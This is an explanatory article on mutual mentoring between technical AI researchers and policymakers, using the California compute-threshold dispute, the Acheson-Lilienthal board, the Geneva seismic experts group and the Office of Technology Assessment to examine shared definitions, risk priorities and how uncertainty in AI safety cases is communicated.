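# Mutual mentoring between technical AI researchers and policy practitioners

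## What is mutual mentoring between AI researchers and policy practitioners?

Mutual mentoring between AI researchers and policy practitioners is a working relationship in which each person teaches the other what they have learned in their own profession. The technical researcher builds, trains, tests or studies AI systems, or the chips they run on. The policy practitioner prepares or makes public decisions, as a legislator, legislative staffer, civil servant, regulator or policy analyst. Few programmes use the term "mutual mentoring". Most of the teaching happens through visits, fellowships, short courses, expert panels, jointly written papers and government institutes that test AI models.

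A dispute in California in 2024 shows what each side was missing. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored a bill to make developers test the most powerful AI models for safety. The bill had to define which models counted as powerful, and it covered those whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and cost at least $100 million. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such counts as a proxy for risk. In a letter to an investment firm that opposed the bill, Wiener defended the threshold as a clear way to exempt many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported both positions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed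 the bill that September.

Hooker and Wiener did partly disagree, since Hooker also expected the thresholds to fail at reducing risk. But they were largely answering different questions. Hooker was asking whether more computing power means more danger, while Wiener needed a rule that companies could use to determine in advance whether they had to run the tests. A count of operations can work for that purpose even if it is a poor measure of danger.

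A legislator who has to defend such a figure also needs to know how much hardware and money it represents. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) calculates this for a high-end Nvidia chip that can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second, assuming that a training run gets 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 16,000 chips running continuously for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost is about $69 million. On these assumptions, a model just over Wiener's computing threshold would have cost less than his $100 million threshold, so the law would not have covered it.

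The arithmetic is easy, but one input is hard to get right. The speed on the chip's datasheet is twice the correct figure because it counts a shortcut that training generally cannot use. A newcomer could not learn this from the datasheet. As Clark puts it, "you just have to know!" Newcomers do make mistakes, as when the ABC News article described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. The rules count the total operations over a whole training run. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take about 125 billion of those chips working at once.

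### How it differs from advice, lobbying and other mentoring

The term "mutual mentoring" comes from universities. *Mutual Mentoring Guide* (Sorcinelli and Yun, 2009), written for academic staff at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, contrasts its model with the usual one, in which a senior colleague guides a junior one. In mutual mentoring, people have several partners of different ranks, choose how to meet, and focus on specific areas of expertise. Both partners benefit, and the junior person directs their own development. The focus on specific expertise and the two-way benefit carry over to AI policy, but the career guidance mostly does not, because neither partner is trying to rise in the other's profession. The US National Academies' *Mentorship defined* adds that mentorship is a working alliance in which people work together over time, so a single briefing does not qualify.

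In mutual mentoring, each person teaches the other. A young engineer might explain model training to a veteran senator, who might explain why a committee will not take up a good amendment until after an election. Reverse mentoring, in which a junior employee teaches a senior one, is designed to have one teacher, though such pairs sometimes end up learning from each other. *Reverse mentoring at work* traces the formal version to General Electric in 1999, when the chief executive, Jack Welch, ordered 500 top managers to find young employees who could teach them about the internet. *Reverse mentoring to enhance research integrity climate* points out that juniors may lack the confidence to teach and seniors may be unwilling to learn.

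One-way advice needs no such return. The expert answers the question and goes home, and need not learn why the official asked it.

Lobbying differs from mentoring in its purpose. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, define lobbying as supporting or opposing specific legislation, and contrast it with the "honest broker", who impartially sets out a range of policy options. This distinction is hard to maintain in AI, because the people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that sell them. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Montreal AI institute Mila, that this invites regulatory capture, where private interests bend public rules to their own ends. Capture can be crude, as with campaign donations, or informational, as when a company swamps the regulator with complex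 material or shares only the evidence that suits it. It can also be cultural, when regulators identify with industry people, defer to their status, or feel loyal to them. Cultural capture is a problem for mentoring because mentoring works by building relationships, and a mentor with a stake in a rule may shift the learner's sympathies even while teaching honestly.

### Two communities

The standard explanation for why researchers and policymakers don't simply ask each other for the knowledge they need dates to the 1970s, when the social scientist Nathan Caplan described them as two communities. They have different values, routines and languages, and they seldom meet. They also work to different timetables. A policymaker interviewed for *National policy-makers speak out* said that researchers are "trying to find answers to an academic question", while policymakers may have to act on a problem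 quickly and without firm information.

According to *Knowledge in process?*, a study of local health policy, Caplan had already proposed a two-way remedy in which researchers would frame their findings to fit the policymaker's world and policymakers would help shape research agendas and study design.

The account has critics, mostly in health policy. *Knowledge in process?* reports Lin and Gibson's objection that political coalitions accept or reject research according to their core beliefs, that institutions shape which research gets through, and that many researchers already work inside the policy world. *New directions in evidence-based policy research* adds that insisting on a gap may polarise people who were neutral.

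The California dispute lends some support to the critics. Hooker, a computer scientist, attacked the threshold, and so did two venture capitalists. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, defended it as the best measure available. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the threshold had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete. Technical people were on every side, and mentoring would not have made them agree. It could have cleared up the confusion between a total and a speed, or between a measure of danger and a rule about who must run tests. The two-communities account explains misunderstandings like these better than it explains conflicts of interest or belief.

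### Interactional expertise

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) give the most useful answer to how much each side has to learn about the other's subject. *Expertise revisited I* distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do specialist work, from interactional expertise, the ability to speak the specialists' language fluently, which a person can have without ever doing the work. An official with interactional expertise in machine learning could not train a model, but could follow an argument between people who do and tell when an answer was weak.

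The term grew out of the years Harry Collins spent among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the detector project LIGO. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already got the noise low enough, so a four-kilometre version would reach the required sensitivity through its extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", which the large machine would need to have enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise of its own, though he dismissed this as boring technical noise and nothing fundamental. Collins had built no apparatus and done no calculations, but he knew enough to spot that the prototype's test conditions differed from those in the large machine.

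An official reading a developer's safety results can similarly ask whether the testers gave the model the tools and time that its users will give it.

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that managers of large technical projects, peer reviewers and funding committees all already depend on interactional expertise. The committees he watched at the US National Science Foundation made technical decisions by talking, with at most a report of the results of calculations. Most meetings where officials make decisions about AI probably work the same way.

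This fluency is slow to acquire, though. Collins needed about ten years of intense contact before he could pass as a gravitational wave physicist in a blind test, and even then the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers for style. Collins and Evans suggest that the fluency fades without regular talk with people who do the work. They also warn that a clear explanation can make listeners feel they understand a science when they do not. Even an excellent briefing carries this risk.

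*Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* therefore proposes the more modest goal of "interactional competence", which means knowing enough to hold a conversation and ask questions that make specialists reflect on ethics and society as they work. That is a sensible target for a legislative aide who covers twenty other subjects. Full interactional expertise is realistic for someone who spends years on AI policy and little else. Neither goal requires learning to do the other person's job. People at any level can test themselves, as Collins and Evans suggest, by asking what kind of question they could not answer.

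Researchers also need to learn the language of policy practitioners. In one case Collins and Evans use, British government scientists gave orders to sheep farmers about radioactive fallout. The scientists, rather than the farmers, needed to learn more of the other side's language, enough to absorb what the farmers knew about sheep. An AI researcher who wants to influence a law is in the same position with the people who draft it.

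A reviewer in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans treat expertise as something an individual has and pay little attention to organisations. This is a serious omission for government, where an official may learn the language well and then move to another department, or hold a post with no say over the decision.

### What each side brings and lacks

Researchers know how developers train and test models, and how little a single test result may show. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task under those conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because it might succeed the following week with a better prompt or an extra tool. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes three uses for such knowledge in government: identifying where intervention is needed, judging whether a proposed policy would work, and building the technical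 means of enforcing it. Practitioners often start with much less technical knowledge. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares US state committee reports with research on human-computer interaction, found that some of the reports did not define AI.

Practitioners know what the law permits, who makes decisions and when, and what anyone can enforce. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind this threshold, which are that someone can measure training compute reliably, that the figure separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful. The last looks especially weak, since the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. A researcher can see this at once, and a practitioner can add that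 Article 51(3) of the Act allows for a new threshold but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically, so somebody has to make the case for a new figure and get it adopted.

Policy practitioners know things about enforcement that researchers may not. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A researcher who designs an elaborate test for every new model ought to know how small that unit is. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a Korean War-era statute to make companies report their largest training runs. Few machine learning researchers would have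 thought to look there. Executive orders are easy to revoke, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

Some evidence suggests that experts value this practical knowledge. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen and Anttila (2025) questioned European policymakers, researchers and campaigners in two rounds in mid-2024. Participants broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical specifics. These are opinions, and they were collected before most of the Act applied.

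*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to check that a system meets the standard. Neither AI researchers nor policy practitioners can fill this gap alone, because how much risk to accept is a political choice, while finding a way to measure it is technical work.

### The arrangements

Von Knebel compares five ways of getting expertise to AI regulators:

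- **Regulatory sandboxes** let companies try out products under supervision and looser rules. Regulators learn at first hand, but a programme can cost six figures or more, and participants may get preferential treatment.
- **Secondments** move staff between sectors for a time. They can build real expertise, and the evidence on conflicts of interest is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later join industry grow friendlier to it in their last year in office.
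- **Advisory councils** are quick and cheap to set up, and easy to ignore or to fill with one interest. The EU's expert group on AI ethics guidelines had four ethicists among 52 members.
- **Public consultations** are open to everyone but favour organisations that can afford detailed submissions.
- **Research partnerships** keep people in contact for longer and blur the line between the regulator and the regulated.

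Regulators receive nearly all of this teaching. The clearest exception in the brief is Singapore's public service leadership programme, which sends civil servants into companies and brings company staff into government.

The table covers a wider set of arrangements, ordered roughly by contact time. The standing panel listed is the EU's Scientific Panel, whose chair and vice-chair joined officials at a meeting in Brussels on 16 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

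| Arrangement | Contact | Example | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing scheme | A few days at each other's workplaces | The Royal Society's scheme in the UK | Exchange visits |
| Short course | Several days, sometimes spread over weeks | Stanford's AI boot camp for US congressional staff | Training |
| Standing expert panel | Occasional meetings over some years | The EU's Scientific Panel | Advice |
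| Co-written paper | Months, part-time | *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | Joint research |
| Regulatory sandbox | Months | The UK Financial Conduct Authority's, from 2016 | Supervised product trials |
| Embedded adviser | About a year, full-time | TechCongress fellowships in the US Congress | Technical advice |
| Secondment | Months to years, full-time | Build Canada Exchange | Filling skill gaps |
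| Government AI institute | Permanent shared employment | The UK AI Security Institute | Testing models and advising government |

As the last column suggests, the founders of most of these arrangements wanted advice, training or joint work. Pairing comes closest to mutual mentoring by design, because each partner visits the other. In the others, mentoring is often a by-product. For example, a fellow who came to explain algorithms learns how a bill dies in committee. Von Knebel warns that borrowed experts can make a regulator more dependent than before, unless its permanent staff learn what the experts know before they leave.

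## What do earlier partnerships between scientists and policymakers show?

Long before AI, governments needed scientists' help to judge some technologies. Three of these partnerships left good records: an American board that planned the control of atomic energy in 1946, a group of seismologists who worked alongside diplomats in Geneva from 1976, and an office that advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. Nobody measured what the participants learned, so the evidence is what they wrote, built and later recalled.

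### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

At the start of 1946 the United Nations was setting up a commission on atomic energy. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, expected to present a plan there but did not have one. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee decided it first needed a report from people who could spend most of their time on the subject, so on 23 January it appointed a board of five consultants.

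The chairman was David Lilienthal, a lawyer who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the only physicist. The other three came from industry: Chester Barnard from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas from the chemical company Monsanto and Harry Winne from General Electric. Thomas and Winne had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, so Lilienthal and Barnard had the most to learn.

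Oppenheimer did much of the teaching. He already had some practice, since he and three other physicists had briefed a committee under the secretary of war in June 1945. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints his later testimony that they tried to explain how new the field was, and that "there was a heck of a lot we didn't know". In 1946 he gave after-dinner lessons to Acheson and John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, drawing the particles as little figures on a borrowed blackboard. Acheson recalled in his memoir, *Present at the Creation*, that Oppenheimer gave up in gentle despair, complaining that his pupils seemed to believe neutrons and electrons were little men.

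The pupils could manage with less physics than that, because the plan depended mostly on two facts. Uranium and thorium were the only suitable raw materials, and the early stages of processing them are the same whether the goal is a power station or a bomb.

The board visited the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and spent days questioning scientists, industrial experts and geologists. From 25 February it met almost continuously to write. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) write in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they began far apart and expected only to list some options, with no recommendation. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan.

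Under earlier proposals, each country would have run its own nuclear industry while international inspectors looked for cheating. The physics made this unattractive, because an inspector in a legal plant would be watching the same processes that a weapons programme needs. The board instead proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities and leave the safe ones to individual countries. Anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

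The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would also do research, partly to keep its inspectors as well informed as the people they inspected. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, singles this out as an attempt to combine technical and diplomatic thinking. The planners knew that people resent being policed, so they wanted inspectors who could also give useful advice.

Acheson's committee changed the plan too. It discussed two drafts with the board and stressed in its covering letter that the United States could hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might cut up to a year from the five a capable country would need to build a bomb.

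The board depended on one physicist, Oppenheimer, and although it learned enough to design an institution partly around his claim about "denaturing", it apparently did not learn enough to challenge that claim. Denaturing meant altering nuclear material so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb, and reversing the process was supposed to take long enough to give the world a warning. Readers questioned this, and according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a group of Manhattan Project scientists had met to review the idea within two weeks of the plan's publication. A historian's notes, Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, quote a later analysis, which Oppenheimer helped to write, that cautioned against relying on denaturing for even a year's warning.

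### What happened when Baruch took over

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal. Wu explains that Truman picked him mainly for his standing with Congress. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had pledged in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards.

Baruch had missed the seven weeks of joint study, and he resented becoming a "messenger boy" for a report that was already public. He asked the board to stay on as advisers, but its members declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. Baruch's colleague John Hancock had not wanted them, because he thought scientists were unbending in science and carried the habit into politics.

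Baruch kept the international authority and added punishments for violators that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and working out the controls afterwards. He also rejected any change to the veto. When the talks stalled, the negotiators turned to a scientific committee, which found no technical reason why control could not work but said political feasibility was not its responsibility. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved its report that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks stopped in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test.

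The board's original plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes. Wu finds that Acheson's committee and the board had said very little about whether the Soviet Union could accept their proposal, which would have put foreigners in positions of authority inside Soviet industry while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. American officials also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, with estimates ranging from 5 to 25 years.

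The board reached a common view through seven weeks of shared study, and Barnard and colleagues had suggested that others might reach the same conclusions through a similar process. Baruch, the Senate and the Soviet government had not gone through that process, so the board's study gave them no reason to share its view.

The State Department convened the board, and at least some of its members seem to have served unpaid. Oppenheimer's lawyer said in 1954 that his client had spent about half his working time since the war as a volunteer on government boards and committees. From 1947 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the committee met about 30 times by mid-1952. In 1949 the commission asked the committee whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb. The committee kept its main report essentially technical and put most of the political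 considerations in two signed annexes. It unanimously opposed a crash programme. Truman decided to go ahead, and the committee turned to the technical problems.

Four years later the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges included his advice on the hydrogen bomb, so separating the technical findings from the political ones had not protected him.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

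A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, largely because governments could not agree on how to check for them. Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves, but seismologists can often tell them apart, for example because an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar size. Small events are harder to identify and require readings from stations in many countries.

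According to Console's *The GSE Story*, Sweden submitted papers on international monitoring to the Geneva disarmament conference in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. The seismologists would consider how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, leaving the diplomats to decide whether to ban tests.

The group began by reviewing research, then designed parts of a monitoring system and tried them out in three large technical tests:

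- **1984:** Stations in dozens of countries sent in measurements that staff had read from their recordings, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was.
- **1991:** Participants also exchanged the recorded waveforms, so that analysts elsewhere could check a reading for themselves.
- **From 1995:** Stations fed a prototype international data centre continuously, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the treaty.

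These tests also gave governments practice in most of what a treaty would later require, because those taking part had to nominate stations, send the data on time and let foreigners analyse it. Scientists could learn which data governments would release, and diplomats could see what a real network detected. Nobody surveyed either group, so this is an inference from how the tests worked.

The conference finally opened negotiations on a full ban in 1994, under a mandate to take the group's work into account (reproduced by the Acronym Institute). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 included a seismic network whose design the group had tested at full scale. Three more networks monitor the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. *Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002) gives the total as 321 stations, 170 of them seismic.

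The group deserves only part of the credit. Corden points out that researchers had been working on seismic instruments and other detection methods for nearly four decades by the time of the negotiations. The group's contribution was to turn some of that research into a shared system that governments had already used by then.

The group lasted for twenty years, even though no one was negotiating a comprehensive ban in Geneva for most of that time, partly because the same people stayed. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary throughout. He also directed NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, for nearly all of that period. Ola Dahlman chaired the group from the early 1980s until 1996, then led the work on verification at the treaty's preparatory commission for another ten years. The Asan Institute's *Asan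 Plenum* notes that he spent his whole career at Sweden's defence research institute. So the group did not have to pay its leaders, because institutes at home employed them and had their own reasons to care about the work.

The group's question was also narrow enough that Soviet and American seismologists could agree on the format of a data message without agreeing on disarmament.

Good technical work did not resolve the political disputes, though. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes more than a decade of political and institutional obstacles to the treaty's entry into force. It is still not in force, although the monitoring network is operating. VERTIC (2019), an organisation that researches treaty verification, proposed a new body of scientists, modelled on the group, to work on how to verify nuclear disarmament.

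### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Geneva group served the governments that appointed its members. Congress wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch, and in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* describes a second aim, early warning of the effects of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on OTA's governing board.

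An assessment started with a request from a congressional committee. OTA staff did the research and writing, and for each large study they recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel criticised plans and drafts but did not have to endorse the result. This let OTA invite people who disagreed, since the report could set out policy options without requiring the panel to settle on one. After a formal review, the governing board authorised the report's release. The report went to the committee that requested it, and every member of Congress got a summary.

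The Office of Technology Assessment's own account of its work, *The Assessment Process*, credits these contacts with helping staff see how technically trained people and lay citizens viewed an issue differently. Staff also learned from committee requests what Congress wanted to know, and the committees got a longer and more technical explanation than any other congressional agency offered. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* counts nearly 800 reports from the office but finds that a report only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact in Congress.

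The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) depended on Congress for its funding, which was roughly $20 million a year by the end. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, their leaders looked for savings. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that Senate Republicans argued the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. OTA's defenders replied that the research service gave quick answers, while OTA did deeper technical analysis. But a full assessment often took more than a year, and a member who needed help before a vote might well have preferred the quick answer.

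Board members of both parties, led by the Republican chairman Amo Houghton, tried to restore funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to its closing report. They failed, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. OTA had built relationships with its board and the committees that used it, but these were too few to win a vote of the whole Congress.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the law that created it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that Congress could revive the office simply by funding it again. The House included $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Congress now gets some of its technical help from fellows who work in members' offices.

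JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, is a lighter arrangement. Its members choose their own successors, hold security clearances and spend part of each summer on questions that government agencies send and pay for. In 1995 JASON concluded that the United States could maintain its existing nuclear weapons without test explosions, which helped President Clinton back a complete test ban in the Geneva talks. Members keep their university jobs, so the group is cheap to sustain, but it still needs a sponsor. When a Pentagon office dropped its contract in 2019, JASON needed funding from other parts of the government.

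### Does the nuclear analogy hold for AI?

Writers on AI have mostly used the Baruch story as a lesson about treaties. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years 1944 to 1951 and conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival. They add that this support can be "tenuous and cynical", and they expect secrecy to matter for future technologies too. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the failure as a warning that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a post on the blog Signore Galilei, suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

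These are reasonable lessons about what states will sign, but the seven weeks before Baruch's appointment are more useful for mentoring. Differences in access to information limit the analogy with AI, however. Barnard and colleagues reported "unlimited access to the entire range of facts" they needed, because the Army controlled the laboratories and General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sat on Acheson's committee. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then put fissionable material under government ownership. AI companies, by contrast, own their leading models and internal test results, and employ most of the experts. A similar board on AI would need the companies' consent, or legal powers like those the European Commission now has to evaluate models, to see much of this information.

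Companies were involved in the earlier partnership too. Three of the board's five members were company executives, and General Electric took over running the government's plutonium plant at Hanford later in 1946, so conflicts of interest were possible then as well. But the government owned the plant and the plutonium, and could check what a contractor told it. An official whose only teacher works for an AI company may have no such check, and the denaturing episode suggests that even an honest teacher's claims need checking.

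The nuclear planners could also explain the danger more easily. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the world had already seen atomic bombs destroy cities, whereas a future technology may cause no such visible harm before governments have to act. Acheson did not understand neutrons well, but he did not need a physicist to persuade him that the bomb mattered. AI researchers and officials often still disagree about how serious a risk is, which takes up time that the board was able to spend on design.

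For AI evaluations, the Geneva group is probably the better example to follow. It shows how technical experts from rival states can work on a narrow measurement problem for years, run trials together and have something ready when politicians want it. An AI version would have to move much faster. The seismic signature of an explosion was the same in 1996 as in 1976, so a method that worked in one test was still useful in the next. An AI model may be obsolete before its testers have agreed on a method, so a group that waited twenty years for its treaty would have to rebuild its tests many times.

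## Why do AI researchers and policymakers misunderstand each other?

People who work on AI policy have had trouble agreeing on what AI is, whereas the seismologists and diplomats in Geneva agreed on what a nuclear explosion was. AI researchers and policymakers also rank the risks of AI differently, lose track of uncertainty, ask each other for things that the technology or the law cannot deliver, and often don't know what to ask. A mentor from the other profession can help with all of these problems, though some apparent misunderstandings are conflicts of interest.

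### One word, two meanings

In 2017 New York City's council created a task force to examine the city's use of automated decision systems, but its members soon got stuck on what counted as one. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a hearing where a city agency objected that the definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its 18 months, the task force was only trying to define which systems needed oversight.

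*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure the difference in definitions behind such disputes. It separated definitions that compare AI with human thought or behaviour from technical definitions, which describe what a system does, such as achieving a specified goal. In a 2019 survey of 98 AI researchers, 18 wrote a definition, and 72% of those 18 gave a technical one. In a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers preferred a technical definition. In 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019, by contrast, 57% of the definitions compared AI with people. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

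The choice of definition affects what a rule covers. In the first survey, 80% of researchers counted automated licence plate readers as AI, but city employees in an earlier study had not. A law aimed at machines that think like people might not cover the plate readers that police already use. The comparison is limited because Krafft and colleagues studied documents instead of asking policymakers, and companies such as Microsoft wrote some of those documents.

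This gap has probably narrowed since then, at least in law. Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, screened 896 academic papers, and found that most definitions in regulations and standards now derive from the OECD's work.

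Researchers and policymakers now misunderstand each other over the boundary between a model and a system. Sun and colleagues define a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus an interface and other components. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. The EU's AI Act gives different duties to the providers of each, so a company that modifies a product needs to know which one it has changed.

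Some ordinary words cause similar confusion. AI researchers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* uses it to mean finding out whether a programme achieved its intended results, and explicitly excludes testing AI systems against technical benchmarks. A researcher who promises a department an evaluation of its chatbot might deliver a benchmark score to an official who wanted to know whether waiting times had fallen.

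Developers often call a model "open" if anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models also requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*.

"Safe" can mean that a model does no harm or that attackers cannot break into it, and a model can meet one definition while failing the other. "Alignment" is also ambiguous. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that the AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the kinds of audit this might require. Checking a model for demographic bias takes quite different methods from checking whether it can copy itself to another computer.

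A mentor can bring out these differences by asking for one example that the word should cover and one that it should not. In New York, a licence plate reader and a spreadsheet formula would have been good first examples. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a shared glossary, workshops and surveys of how researchers and policymakers use key terms. These would help only up to a point. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that describing AI in psychological terms leads organisations to choose the wrong controls, and that they will repeat the same errors with new words if they keep the same assumptions. One of its examples is Microsoft's limit on the number of turns in a chatbot conversation, though the paper concedes that the engineers might have chosen the same limit whatever words they used.

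### Different lists of worries

People who agree on what AI is may still disagree about which risks matter most. *Regulating AI* compares the risks that policymakers and researchers mention. It found AI committees in 31 US states, 18 of which had published a report, and recorded every risk in those reports. To represent research on human-computer interaction, it used the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. The table shows the share of documents in each group that mentioned each risk.

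| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 27% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

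With only 18 reports, 16% means three reports and 5% means one. The comparison is also uneven, as its researchers admit. They chose research documents that classify risks, which will list more risks than a committee report that may be five pages long. But that difference cannot explain why the state reports mentioned unequal performance and lack of transparency more often than the research did.

The committees' jobs probably explain part of the pattern. Eleven of the reports gave economic growth as a motive, and ten gave better government services. A state that screens benefit claims with software is accountable if the software works worse for one group of residents, but it has little control over weapons development. Wiener's bill in California shows that state legislators can address severe risks if they want to, so the limits of state power are not the whole explanation.

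Researchers also differ among themselves in how they rank AI issues. In Krafft and colleagues' 2019 survey, 83% of AI researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI, while 42% said the same of existential threats to humanity. An official who knows just one researcher could easily mistake that person's priorities for the whole field's.

In a mentoring pair, the official can explain which risks the committee has power over and what residents complain about. The researcher can then connect a neglected risk to something the committee already runs. For example, the researcher could point out that AI-enabled cyberattacks, which may sound like a matter for the federal government, could target the state's own benefits database.

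### Uncertainty gets lost

Officials often have to make yes-or-no decisions, while researchers usually have a probability that holds only under certain conditions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information can be lost when that probability becomes a yes-or-no answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its conclusion tends to be an unqualified statement, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk."

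Suppose that a conclusion depends on seven independent claims and fails if any one of them is false. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each claim, their confidence in the conclusion is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they need about 99.3% confidence in every claim. Barrett and colleagues got the 99.3% figure from a small fragment of a safety case on cyber misuse, and a full case would have many more parts. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence, especially in claims about future events. An argument with several independent lines of support might justify more confidence in its conclusion.

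One recommendation is to present the result differently to different readers. Safety engineers and auditors work with the full argument, including the confidence in each claim and the unresolved doubts, so they can decide what to investigate next. An executive who has to approve or stop a deployment should get a simple diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the strength of the argument, scientific agreement and overall numerical confidence. A short text in plain English can go with the diagram, and it should define "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a given chance of losing more than a given number of lives or dollars.

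Barrett and colleagues' advice on describing risk is more doubtful. They suggest writing that harm has a 10% chance of happening rather than a 90% chance of being avoided, because people take more risks when they read the reassuring version. A mentor who chooses the wording for its effect has begun to steer the decision, so it seems fairer to give both versions.

They also recommend testing the diagram on its intended readers. A mentor can do this informally by asking the official to explain what the result means and what new evidence would change it.

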